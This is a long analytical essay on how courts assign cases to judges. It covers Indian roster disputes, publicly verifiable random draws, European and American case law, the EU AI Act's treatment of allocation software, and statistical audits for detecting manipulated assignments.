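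In March, Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court to deploy AI to end human role in case listing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had become entrenched in their posts and that outdated technology had helped hide improper case allocation. According to the report, the court would transfer staff and let AI list cases and allocate them to benches without human intervention. Some other coverage, such as Goreja's *Supreme Court to deploy AI system for case listing, bench allocation* (2026), relied on the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm the plan.

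LatestLaws' *SC develops New Software to assist Case Listing and Bench Allocation* (2026) gave a more modest version almost at once, describing software that would assist the Chief Justice, who would keep the power to assign cases. In Supreme Court Observer's *The Master and the machine*, the court is only "exploring" the use of AI, and the lawyer Mahfooz Nazki points out that listing was already automated. In support of Nazki's point, the Supreme Court of India (2026) told lawyers in a March notice that listing was automatic, with bail and other urgent matters coming up within two working days and other new cases on the next Monday or Friday.

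Draft regulations released in June would let courts use AI to find defects in new filings, prepare the daily lists, schedule hearings and prioritise cases, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The article does not list choosing the bench among these uses. In August the court assigned three judges to work on simpler lists and a uniform order of hearings, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court forms judges' panel to streamline listing of cases*.

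The original mistake was the registry's failure to connect a new petition with an old one. A program that searches for similar cases and shows the matches to a clerk could have caught it, without AI choosing the judges. The investigation's other finding, improper allocation by staff, is a better argument for automating allocation. But if the Chief Justice can still move cases afterwards, automation limits only the staff.

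A dispute in November showed how much that matters. Justice Ahsanuddin Amanullah's bench had turned a student's quarrel with a private university and a Chennai building case into nationwide inquiries. Kant moved both cases to other benches. The bench had spent about nine months widening the Chennai case, and its next hearing was days away.

The decision was based on the roster, under which only benches led by the seven most senior judges hear public interest cases, and Amanullah is ninth (Choudhury, *Supreme Court shifts pan-India unauthorised construction case from Justice Ahsanuddin Amanullah Bench*). A bench that sees a wider public interest in a case has to refer it to the Chief Justice. Roy reports in *No religious angle in reassignment of cases* that Kant had reminded the judges of this more than a month earlier and waited in vain for referrals. Roy's sources deny a newspaper report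 that Kant acted to avoid a religious controversy over a case about stray cattle.

In this dispute, both the bench and the Chief Justice changed an allocation after it was made. A bench that widens an ordinary case can give itself a type of case that the roster would have sent elsewhere. In moving the case, the Chief Justice chooses its new judges, knowing the facts and how the hearings have gone. A neutral rule would move a case automatically as soon as it changed category and draw its new bench at random from the seven that may hear it, so nobody would have to wait for a referral or guess at the Chief Justice's reasons.

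By early December 2026 the court was listing cases automatically under the roster and reassigning some by order of the Chief Justice. Reports from that autumn don't describe AI choosing benches. In October the former Supreme Court judge A. S. Oka called for a roster that rules out manual intervention (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Needs Proper Roster Ruling Out Manual Intervention Of CJI*). He objected that the roster assigns the same category to several benches, so someone has to choose between them. For India's High Courts, however, the Supreme Court has been moving toward accepting manual assignment by chief justices. If a High Court's chief justice assigns a particular case to a particular judge by special order, the parties can't object (Anjum, 2026, *Specific Assignment Of Case By Chief Justice As Master Of Roster*).

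### A draw that outsiders can repeat

A court can make most of these interventions visible by letting outsiders repeat its draws. Żankowski proposes that the court publish the inputs, such as the list of judges and their allocation shares, and take its random numbers from a public source, such as a lottery. Anyone could then calculate which judge should have got the case, whatever code runs on the ministry's computer.

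Some inputs have to stay confidential for a while, including the judges' loads and the reasons for their absences. The court can use a hash function to let others check these inputs later. The function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file that gives the same string. So if the court publishes the hash of a file on Friday and the file six months later, anyone can check that the file hasn't changed in between.

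The court should add a long random string to the file before hashing it and keep that string secret until it opens the file. Otherwise an outsider could work out the contents by hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the court's hash. With ten judges, there are only 1,023 possible lists of eligible judges, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second.

A weekly draw could then work like this:

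1. On Friday at noon, the court closes the batch of new cases and gives each one a random code. From then until the draw, nobody can change any setting.
2. It publishes the eligible judges for each code, in a fixed order. It also publishes the hash of a confidential file with the parties' names, the judges' loads and the reason for every exclusion.
3. It uses a public random number that doesn't exist yet, from a source it named long before, such as the first national lottery draw after Friday noon.
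4. It applies a published formula to the number and the lists, and announces the judges.
5. It opens the confidential file to auditors at once and publishes what it can a few months later.

Żankowski also suggests share prices as a source of randomness, but a trader with enough money can move a closing price by a cent, which may be enough to change the judge. A supervised lottery is harder to influence, and so is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a signed random number at fixed times. A beacon suits courts that draw every day. The court also has to specify in advance which draw it will use. If it could choose between Saturday's lottery and Sunday's after seeing both, it would have two chances to get the judge it wanted.

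### Three claims on a Friday

The eviction court has three new claims. Judge Adler can't hear the second one because Adler's sister works for the claimant. On Saturday the public source gives the number 583207914466. The published formula assigns each claim four of the digits, divides that four-digit number by the number of eligible judges and adds one to the remainder, as SLPS does.

| Claim | Eligible judges, in order | Digits | Remainder | Judge |
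|---|---|---|---|---|
| R41 | Adler, Brandt, Costa, Dunn | 5832 | 0 | first: Adler |
| K07 | Brandt, Costa, Dunn | 0791 | 2 | third: Dunn |
| T93 | Adler, Brandt, Costa, Dunn | 4466 | 2 | third: Costa |

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check this. (A real system would use longer numbers, since 10,000 possible values don't divide evenly by three, though the difference here is only one in 10,000.)

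Zenith also filed claim R41, through a subsidiary with no link to Adler's sister, and a clerk wants it to go to a landlord-friendly judge. On Saturday evening, once the number, 5832, is known, the clerk could mark Adler and Brandt as absent. That would leave two judges, and because 5832 divided by two leaves no remainder, the claim would go to Costa. Moving Dunn to the top of the list would be even simpler. But the court published the list and its order on Friday, so both changes would be obvious.

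A better-prepared clerk marks Adler and Brandt as absent on Friday morning. The published list then contains only Costa and Dunn, and the arithmetic is correct, so this time people have to spot the problem. Adler was at work on Friday and can see that the list for R41 is wrong. If Adler complains and the clerk then adds a conflict of interest to the confidential file, the file no longer matches its hash.

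The hash proves only that the inputs have not changed since it was computed, so a false entry made before then will pass every mathematical test. The court should therefore publish the lists before the draw, when judges and parties can still object. In the Indian case, an opposing party noticed the mistake.

Publishing the lists early might lead a claimant who dislikes the eligible judges to withdraw and refile. The court can remove this incentive by still drawing a judge for each withdrawn claim and sending any refiled copy to that judge.

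### Logs, exceptions and redraws

The log should record the time, the person, the old and new values and the reason for every change to a setting. Malak Bhatt, another lawyer whom Supreme Court Observer interviewed, wants something similar for urgent listing in India, with recorded reasons and a way to challenge the decision. To make later edits detectable, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, and the court can publish the latest hash each evening. Deleting an entry would change every hash after it, so they would no longer match the published ones. Entries about a judge's health can stay confidential.

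A log is of little use if the person ordering the interference controls it. In Skopje, the court president allegedly gave the orders to clerks who worked for him. Requiring two clerks to approve each change would not have helped much, since he could have ordered both to approve it. A court is better protected if a copy of the log goes to an outside body every day and clerks can report improper orders outside the court.

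The outside body should also check that the number of cases with a judge equals the number of draws plus the number of published exceptions, such as refiled and related cases. If 5,000 cases have judges and the court can account for only 4,960, someone has assigned the other 40 another way. This check doesn't require cryptography or a public source of random numbers.

Redraws need their own limits. Sometimes a judge has to leave a case and the court must choose another, but a clerk could also invent conflicts to force a redraw. Suppose a clerk wants Dunn, four judges are eligible, and each judge who leaves is excluded from later draws. With one invented conflict, the chance of getting Dunn rises from 25% to 50%, and with two it rises to 75%. If the court drew from all four every time, the chance would rise more slowly, but a judge with a genuine conflict could be drawn again.

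It is therefore more important to control who can start a redraw. The person who decides whether the first judge has to leave should not know which judge would get the case next, so the court should take the new number from the next public draw. If it used Saturday's number to rank all four judges in advance, everyone would know who came second, and the clerk would invent a conflict only when that was Dunn. The court should also publish how often each judge leaves a case after a draw, and why.

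This kind of openness may be easier for courts to accept than publishing their code. In July 2026, India's Supreme Court refused a petition for public access to its case management software, raising security and privacy concerns (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects PIL Seeking Access To Source Code*). Repeating a draw requires only the lists, the formula and the public number. The court can keep the rest of its software private, as long as the part that picks the judge gives the same result that others get from the formula.

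## What the law requires of an allocator

A court that lets outsiders repeat its draws does more than European law requires. No European treaty requires courts to allocate cases randomly or with software. The main requirement comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives people the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "established by law". Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the phrase and adds "previously".

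These words are clearly meant to stop a government from creating a special court for its opponents. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, also extends them to the choice of judges in each case. A court that breaks its own allocation rules can therefore fail to be a lawful tribunal in a particular case, even if it is long established and its judges are honest.

### Reassigned cases in Strasbourg

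In *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010), a company was trying to enforce a debt. The president of the district court changed the court's work schedule, which moved the case to him, and decided it the same day. The Strasbourg court found a violation and held that rules on assigning cases must be particularly clear and have safeguards against even the appearance of arbitrariness.

In *Miracle Europe v. Hungary* (2016), the court again found a violation, although this time a statute allowed the transfer. The head of the office that runs Hungary's courts had moved a company's lawsuit out of Budapest, citing workload. The statute set no criteria for choosing which cases to move.

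Neither company had to prove that its new judge was biased. The legal test concerns who had discretion and whether a rule limited it, so it differs from statistical neutrality. A president who picks judges on a whim may violate Article 6 without favouring anyone, and a clear published rule may comply even if it sends all of one landlord's claims to the same judge.

A small allocation mistake, such as a clerk entering one day of sick leave wrongly, probably does not invalidate a judgment. The analogy is with *Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), a case about how a judge was appointed. The Strasbourg court asked whether the breach of national law was obvious, whether it affected a fundamental rule, and whether the national courts had properly reviewed it.

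### Germany's lawful judge

Germany has the strictest version of the principle. Under Article 101 of its constitution, nobody may be deprived of their lawful judge. Before each year begins, a committee in each court, made up mostly of elected judges, adopts a plan for distributing that year's cases. The committee can change it during the year only for reasons listed in statute, such as an overloaded panel or a judge's long absence.

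In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the same idea within panels. If a panel has more members than a case needs, written rules must determine in advance which of them will sit. Each case should reach its judges "blindly", based on general features that the court hearing the case chose beforehand.

The plan doesn't have to involve chance. Courts can distribute cases by subject, order of arrival or a party's initial. If a court uses the defendant's initial, an insurer meets the same judges every time somebody sues it. Like the alphabetical rule in the eviction court, such a plan lets outsiders easily predict the judge, although insiders would find it hard to manipulate. A trained model that picks the judge would be hard to fit into this system, because nobody could tell from the plan which judge would get a case.

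### Polish judges who lost their cases

The EU's Court of Justice can rule on national courts because Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union obliges member states to provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies. Most of its Polish cases have been about how judges were appointed. In *W.Ż.* (2021), it held that a court must treat a judge's order as void if the appointment clearly broke fundamental rules, undermined the integrity of the outcome and gave people reasonable doubts about the judge's independence.

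More recent cases are about allocation itself. In October 2021 the college of the regional court in Słupsk, a body that helps to run the court, took about 70 pending cases from one of the court's judges without her consent. It gave no reasons, didn't send her the decision and refused to let her see it. According to *Niezawisłość sędziowska* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its judgment of 6 March 2025, a decision like this needs objective and precise criteria and a statement of reasons, because otherwise nobody can rule out that it was arbitrary or a hidden punishment. The court's summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice Fifth Chamber, 6 March 2025*, indicates that national courts have to disregard a withdrawal of cases that doesn't meet these requirements.

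There must also be some way to challenge an allocation. Polish law had barred appeal courts from considering breaches of the random allocation rules. In a judgment published in the EU's Official Journal as *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a country cannot bar such review altogether.

The Court of Justice has been more lenient when administrators add judges than when they take cases away. In August 2025, it accepted an arrangement in which two judges from the labour chamber of Poland's Supreme Court sat in the civil chamber for three months, on panels of three with one civil judge (Court of Justice of the EU, *Independence of judges*, 2025). Filipek, in *Decline of Judicial Independence Standards in EU Law?*, objects that the judges had not consented, that the transfer lacked any genuine justification and that they could not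 challenge it in court.

Filipek's objection mainly concerns the judges' position, but litigants can also object. The two visitors formed a majority on each panel, so whoever sent them chose judges who could outvote the one who belonged there. Poland's 2025 ordinance on three-judge panels raises the same issue. Its opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), arguing that it departs from the draw prescribed by statute.

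A decision can be void if the body that made it isn't a lawful tribunal. In 2021 a chamber of the Polish Supreme Court reopened a dispute over crossword magazines that another court had settled for good in 2006. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in September 2025 that a national court must treat such a decision as void if EU law's priority over national law requires it (*A national court must consider the judgment of a higher court*, 2025).

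But one defect in an appointment doesn't automatically disqualify a judge. The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) held in March that national courts must weigh all the circumstances of the appointment. Two common complaints about Polish appointments were not enough to disqualify a judge, even together: the role of the restructured council that nominates judges, and the lack of a remedy for candidates it rejected.

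### Rowicz: a release followed by a draw

Case C-159/25, *Rowicz* (an invented name), was the first in which the Court of Justice had to consider the software that picks the judge. According to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question on AI-driven judge*, it began with two appeals over late commercial payments in the Warsaw regional court. The Warsaw court's college released the judge who had the cases, and SLPS, the ministry's random allocation system, drew a replacement. The Warsaw court then asked the Court of Justice whether a court composed this way was still a lawful tribunal.

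On the Warsaw court's account, the release was illegal. The statutory grounds for it did not exist, and nothing lasting prevented the first judge from hearing the appeals. The questions, which the Court of Justice of the EU published as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), also raise several objections to SLPS:

- The justice minister, a member of the executive, developed the system and wrote the rules for it in a ministerial regulation.
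- Neither the judges nor the parties can see the source code or check how vulnerable the software is to errors and manipulation. The only public information is on an official website.
- The system fails to spread work evenly, which delays some parties' cases more than others.
- A judge has no way to challenge an allocation in court.

The complaint about workload is more plausible across categories than within one, because SLPS balances each category separately.

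EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, a commentary written before the judgment, argues that if the college had no right to remove the first judge, randomly choosing a second one only made the result look like chance. It also argues that secret code puts the parties in an impossible position, because courts normally presume that an official procedure was correct until somebody shows otherwise, which a party cannot do without inspecting the procedure.

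Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the court on the case, gave his Opinion on 19 March 2026. He proposed three answers:

1. EU law rules out legislation that lets a court's college take cases from a judge without criteria and reasons, whether or not the judge agreed.
2. It allows a random draw without human intervention if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and undue interference.
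3. It doesn't require a remedy for the judge, provided that the parties, or the court itself, can raise the legality of the allocation during the case.

Spielmann saw the human decision before the draw as the main problem. He did not propose a right to see the source code, and secrecy would matter only in judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The judgment of 15 October 2026

According to Rzeczpospolita, the Court of Justice ruled that a court is an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law even if software drew its judges at random after the original judge asked to be released from the cases and was. This holds even though the original judge has no remedy against the reallocation. The Court of Justice added that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

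The ruling is close to the Opinion on the remedy and the draw but departs from it on consent. Spielmann wanted criteria and reasons for every withdrawal, while the court accepted the new bench after a withdrawal the judge had requested. Consent also seems to separate this case from the one in Słupsk, where the judge lost her cases against her will. The Warsaw court had described the release in this case as arbitrary and did not mention a request in its questions.

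Consent protects the judge much better than it protects the litigants. In the eviction court, Zenith Properties normally has a 50% chance of getting Costa or Dunn, who usually side with landlords. Suppose that Adler, under pressure or out of fear, asks to be released from every Zenith claim. A quarter of the claims go to Adler first, and the second draw sends two thirds of those to Costa or Dunn. Zenith's chance rises to

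1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 2/3.

If Brandt did the same, the figure would be 100%, with every release voluntary and every draw random. Spielmann's stricter rule would at least produce a written reason for each release, which an auditor could compare with the claimant's name. A court can adopt that rule itself, and the judgment contains no reason against doing so.

The ruling also doesn't settle whether transparent rules require open source code. Poland has published a detailed description of the algorithm, and the ministry could argue that this is enough. A litigant could argue that published rules exclude interference only if someone can check that the software follows them. The holding, as Rzeczpospolita sets it out, is compatible with both readings, so a court that wants to be safe should plan for the litigant's.

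### Should the code be public?

In 2017 the Moje Państwo Foundation filed a freedom-of-information request for the Polish allocation algorithm, and the justice ministry refused it. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm was public information, which led the ministry to publish its first description. The code stayed secret, and the Warsaw judges were still complaining about that in 2025.

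Defenders of secrecy have a real concern that lawyers who know exactly how the system chooses can file when the odds suit them. It applies much more to the judges' loads than to the rules, which are easy to work out from results. Suppose the ministry had never disclosed that SLPS draws from the four judges with the lightest loads. If all ten judges in a division had equal odds, the chance that ten draws in a row would all go to the four with the lightest loads is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. Anyone with ten consecutive draw reports could therefore see that the draw isn't uniform, so keeping the rule secret would delay a determined law firm by a few weeks.

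A second argument against publishing the code is that it helps attackers find flaws. Cryptographers have long answered this with a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An allocator has little to keep secret in this sense, mainly the loads and a random number that hasn't been generated yet. Secrecy also doesn't protect against insiders, who already have access. Still, publishing old code full of known flaws would be reckless. A court can reasonably have outside experts review and repair the code first, and keep its passwords and network details private.

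Disclosing the code also has limits, because few litigants could read it and publishing it doesn't prove that the ministry's computer runs it. Most litigants would learn more about how their own case was assigned from a draw that outsiders can repeat.

In July 2026, India's Supreme Court refused access to the source code of the software it uses to allocate cases, citing security and privacy. The security concern had some weight, because the software does far more than allocate cases. Privacy was a weaker reason, because the confidential material is in the database, not the code.

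### What counts as AI under the EU's AI Act

The Warsaw court also cited the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, and CADE describes SLPS as AI-powered. That label is almost certainly wrong. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. SLPS sorts judges by load and picks one with a random number, and people wrote both steps. A trained model that predicts how long a case will take is different, because it has inferred its rule from data.

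The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including AI that helps judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. Recital 61 exempts purely ancillary administrative tasks that "do not affect the actual administration of justice in individual cases". Its examples include communication between staff and removing names from judgments.

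The exemption for purely ancillary tasks depends on their effect on individual cases, and judge effects show that the choice of judge can change who wins. An allocator that uses a trained model to choose the judge therefore has a weak claim to the exemption, even though allocation looks like office work and the recital mentions administrative tasks in general.

The system isn't necessarily high-risk. Choosing a judge isn't researching facts or applying the law, so allocation doesn't fit the annex's wording, and a recital cannot add a use that the annex leaves out. Allocation may be covered by neither the annex nor the recital.

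Allocation software may also fall under the employment entry in Annex III of the AI Act, which includes AI that helps "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits". A model that sends cases to judges according to their past speed or reversal rate roughly fits that description. Judges are not ordinary employees, but the Court of Justice held in 2020 that an Italian justice of the peace could count as a worker under EU labour law. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk label if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption excludes software that profiles people, and scoring judges on their performance is probably profiling.

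The table applies this reading to the main kinds of allocator. No court has confirmed it.

| Allocation software | AI system? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw by written rules, like SLPS | no | no |
| Draw with a fixed table of case weights | no | no |
| Trained complexity score that only updates loads after the draw | yes | probably not |
| Trained complexity score that decides which group of judges hears a case | yes | arguable, since it affects individual cases |
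| Trained model that matches cases to judges by their records | yes | probably, under the employment entry |
| Trained model that only flags possible duplicate filings for a clerk | yes | probably not |

A pending case may clarify how broadly the court reads the entry on justice. According to EU Law Radar, a court in Sofia has asked whether software that a court expert used for a report is a high-risk system, and whether the Act applies to a dispute that predates it.

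The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, the provider of a high-risk allocator will have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

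These duties would cover an opaque matching model but not a biased alphabetical rule, since the rule isn't AI. A court that used a simple draw would also fall outside the Act, but it would still have to be a tribunal established by law, because that requirement applies whatever technology a court uses.

### American courts write their own rules

In the United States, a single statute, section 137 of title 28 of the US Code, governs case allocation in federal trial courts. The judges of each court divide the work by their own rules and orders. The chief judge applies those rules and assigns cases wherever they are silent. If the judges can't agree on rules, a regional council of judges makes them. The statute has no general requirement of a random draw, so the Judicial Conference could only recommend district-wide draws in 2024.

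Congress has required random assignment in at least one area of law. ASCAP and BMI, the two largest American organisations that license music for public performance, operate under old antitrust settlements, and the judge who supervised a settlement used to decide disputes over its licence fees. Since 2018 the court has had to assign each fee dispute at random to another judge. The Constitution does not prevent Congress from doing the same for patents or suits over national policy, and the 2023 bill to cap any judge's share at 25% relied on that power.

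American litigants have little to enforce. In *Sinito v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a defendant has no right to a particular judge or method of assignment. Even if a court breaks its own rules, the defendant has to show that the mistake caused some harm. Under the Strasbourg approach, by contrast, the breach itself can be enough. The American test is hard to meet, since nobody can know how the judge who should have had the case would have decided it.

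### India's master of the roster

In India the chief justice alone has the power to allocate cases, both in the Supreme Court and in each High Court. In January 2018 four of the Supreme Court's most senior judges complained at a press conference that chief justices had sent important cases to their preferred benches without a rational basis. Later that year the former law minister Shanti Bhushan asked the court to give the power to the five most senior judges jointly. The court refused. It accepted that the Chief Justice must use the power fairly, but considered a group decision on each allocation unworkable.

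The strongest argument for the Indian rule is speed. Thousands of cases must be assigned each month, and repeated challenges to the assignments would cause delay. But speed favours a fixed roster at least as much as personal discretion, because a roster assigns most cases without anyone having to decide where they go.

In India, by contrast, a ruling reported on 1 December 2026 bars parties from objecting to a High Court chief justice's special assignment. A litigant in Budapest could complain to the European Court of Human Rights that an official had moved a case without published criteria, but an Indian litigant in the same position has to accept the new judge. Even a perfectly random allocator can't protect the litigant if the chief justice makes the special assignment after the draw.

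## Auditing the allocator for bias and manipulation

Litigants can rarely tell whether an allocator followed its rule. An auditor can find out by comparing the assignments a court made with those the rule should have produced. The auditor collects the logs, groups similar cases, works out what the rule predicts for each group, tests the difference and interprets the result.

### Collecting the logs

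The logs have to cover every case that entered the system, including those that claimants later withdrew. For each draw, they should record the time, the case's category at that moment, the eligible judges with their odds, and the judge drawn. The auditor also needs a list of later changes of judge and of cases assigned to a judge without a draw.

Many researchers who rely on random assignment skip this step. Thorley (2019), in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, lists the problems that most often spoil their comparisons: judges with unequal odds of receiving a case, changes of judge after the draw, cases missing from the data for non-random reasons, and assignments that weren't random. Thorley also surveyed the 30 largest state criminal courts in the United States to see how often their procedures cause these problems.

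Missing cases can make a fair draw look biased. Suppose a landlord, Zenith, files 200 claims, and the draw assigns 50 each to judges Adler, Brandt, Costa and Dunn. Zenith then withdraws 20 of Adler's claims and 20 of Brandt's because those judges often side with tenants. A log of decided cases would show an uneven split of 30, 30, 50 and 50. Only the full log would show that the draw was even and the withdrawals were selective. The auditor should therefore count each case under the first judge drawn and examine later changes separately.

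### Defining the groups

The groups should be the court's published categories, as they stood when each case was drawn, because reconstructing them afterwards is hard. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026), a study of Philadelphia, tried to reconstruct them from the hearing calendar. Narrower groups made cases more similar across judges but left fewer cases to compare. The chosen version kept only 28.6% of eligible cases, and the balance was still moderate.

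If the groups are too broad, opposite kinds of steering can cancel out. Take the version of the eviction court in which Adler is harder on landlords over unpaid rent and Brandt over disrepair, and suppose someone steers Zenith's claims accordingly:

| Zenith's claims | Adler | Brandt | Costa | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent | 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Disrepair | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

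The totals are perfectly even, although Zenith got the judge it wanted in a large share of its claims. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a recruitment system at Barcelona's public employment agency, similarly found parity overall but substantial disparities at particular stages and in particular sectors. A court's auditor should test each stage separately, from the choice of category to any redraw.

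### A balance test on 200 claims

Now take a year in which Zenith's 200 claims all belong to one category and the rule gives the four judges equal odds. The rule predicts 50 claims each. Dunn received 68, Adler 44, Brandt 46 and Costa 42. The usual balance test adds up the squared differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E, each divided by E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = (18² + 6² + 4² + 8²) / 50 = 440 / 50 = 8.8.

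The test has 3 degrees of freedom, because once three judges' counts are known, the fourth follows from the total of 200. A fair draw gives a chi-square value above 7.81 only 5% of the time, and a value of at least 8.8 about 3% of the time. The auditor would therefore flag these claims for investigation.

This test is right for a uniform draw but misleading for a load-balanced one. Suppose the court instead draws between the two judges with the lightest loads, as the Polish system SLPS would with four judges. Dunn returned from a long leave that year with a light load, and so was in the pool for 140 of Zenith's claims. The expected count for judge j is the sum of that judge's logged odds over all the claims,

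E_j = Σ p_ij,

where p_ij is judge j's chance of getting claim i. Each judge in a pool has a 50% chance, so the expected count is half the number of pools.

| Judge | Claims received | Expected with equal odds | Pools that included the judge | Expected from the logged odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 44 | 50 | 88 | 44 |
| Brandt | 46 | 50 | 86 | 43 |
| Costa | 42 | 50 | 86 | 43 |
| Dunn | 68 | 50 | 140 | 70 |

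With the right expected counts, χ² falls from 8.8 to 0.3, and the suspicious year looks ordinary.

The threshold changes too. When a judge isn't in the pool, luck can't affect whether that judge gets the claim, so the counts vary less than in a uniform draw. With pools of two out of four judges, χ² exceeds about 5.2 in only 5% of honest draws, so an auditor who keeps the textbook threshold of 7.81 will miss some steering. If every judge had been in 100 pools and the counts were 65, 45, 46 and 44, χ² would be 6.0. That is below the textbook threshold, but honest draws from those pools would produce a χ² that high only about 3% of the time.

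### Replaying the draw

The auditor doesn't need to derive a new threshold for every rule. A computer can replay the draws and show how uneven honest results would be:

1. For each of Zenith's claims, take the logged pool and odds, and draw a judge with fresh random numbers.
2. Count the claims each judge receives and calculate χ² from the logged odds.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of replays that are at least as uneven as the real year. If it is below 5%, flag the claims.

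Researchers have used the same idea on other court data. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) tested whether Brazilian small claims courts assigned cases at random by comparing the real assignments with simulated ones. The standard test is unreliable there because the courts averaged only 1.74 judges and about ten cases per judge. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tested whether showing a judge a risk score in earlier cases affected later decisions. It repeatedly redrew which of 1,891 cases came with a score, and the real result was not unusual compared with the redraws (p = 0.71).

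Replaying fixed pools works well when the litigant's claims are a small part of the court's work. It fails for a litigant who files most of the cases, because each draw then changes the pools for that litigant's later claims. With ten judges and 500 cases, the Polish rule usually keeps the gap between the busiest and least busy judge to 1 or 2 cases, but a replay with fixed pools would predict a gap of about 20. The auditor would then accept a gap of 12, which should have caused alarm. For such a litigant, the auditor has to simulate the whole year, starting from the January loads and updating them after each draw.

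Neither version catches a clerk who removes judges before the draw if the replay starts from the same altered pools, so the auditor must test the pools as well. If staff excluded Adler without a recorded conflict from 24 of Zenith's 200 claims (12%) but only 40 of the 800 others (5%), the gap is more than three standard errors. The settings log should then show who made the exclusions.

### After a claim pattern fails the test

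A flagged result calls for an investigation but doesn't prove misconduct. The auditor should first look for missing cases, wrong categories and related cases that skipped the draw, and can then repeat the test on the following year's claims. An honest allocator has a 5% chance of failing each test, so its chance of failing both is 1 in 400.

The auditor should also estimate how much the imbalance affects outcomes, because in a very large court a difference can pass any statistical threshold and still change almost nothing. In the uniform draw, Dunn received 18 more of Zenith's claims than expected. If Dunn finds for landlords 25 percentage points more often than the other judges, that gave Zenith between four and five extra wins.

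### Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court illustrates the problem of large numbers. The judge who receives a case there can decide some matters alone or take the case to a panel or the full court. Public interest in the draw grew with the huge Car Wash corruption investigation, particularly after the judge handling its cases died. The court said only that a closed-source algorithm assigns cases at random, while taking into account related cases, judges' caseloads and how many cases each judge had already received.

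Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, analysed nearly 629,000 cases that the court assigned between February 2008 and July 2017. They grouped the cases by day and by class, such as habeas corpus petitions, which gave 22,720 assignments in the 14 largest classes. Their model estimates the chance that a case goes to each of the court's 11 seats, or chairs. For a chair that can receive cases,

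ln(P(chair j) / P(chair 1)) = a + b × (chair j's share of the class since 2001),

where a depends on the chair and the class, and b on the chair. Chairs that can't receive cases, because they are empty or belong to the court's president, have a probability of zero. A simpler version leaves out the past share.

If all chairs were treated equally, each would have a 1 in 11 (9.1%) probability of receiving a case. In the simpler model, every class of case differed from this by more than chance could explain, and in the fuller model all but one did. Most differences were small, and few probabilities exceeded 15%. In several classes, including direct challenges to the constitutionality of laws, some chairs were clearly more likely to receive cases even after the model allowed for past shares.

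Marcondes and colleagues didn't conclude that the process was biased. Their data didn't identify related cases, which skip the draw, or include the judges' caseloads, which the court said it considered. Either could explain the differences. The largest class contains about 229,000 cases, so the standard error of a chair's share is only 0.06 percentage points, and a share of 9.4% instead of 9.1% would be statistically significant. Since the court never claimed to give the chairs equal odds, some departure from equal shares was almost inevitable. If the court had released the pool and odds for each draw, the researchers could have compared the assignments with its actual rule. Without that information, they could rule out very large overall biases but couldn't judge any individual assignment.

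### Judges on American appeals panels

Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested the long-held assumption among scholars that American federal appeals courts form their three-judge panels at random. They studied 10,364 panels that heard oral arguments in the 12 regional courts between September 2008 and August 2013, and counted the judges on each panel who had been appointed by a Republican president. They then simulated each court's panels 100,000 times, keeping every judge's actual share of the work, and compared the real counts with the simulated averages.

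At a 10% significance threshold, four of the 12 courts showed evidence of non-random panels. The evidence was strongest for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. It had 505 panels without a Republican appointee, compared with an average of 442 in the simulations, and its χ² was 21.8. If all 12 courts assigned panels at random, four or more would show such evidence less than 3% of the time.

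An earlier draft drew criticism from two computer scientists. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, pointed out that it had run 12 tests on each court and reported that seven courts had failed at least one. If the tests were independent, even a perfectly random court would fail at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^12 = 72%.

On average, more than eight of the 12 courts would fail by chance, so seven failures were not evidence of bias. The tests were also not independent, because the number of panels with one Republican appointee depends on the number with none, two or three.

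They also objected to the draft's counting each day of a multi-day panel as a new panel. If every panel sits for three days, this triples χ² without adding any new draws.

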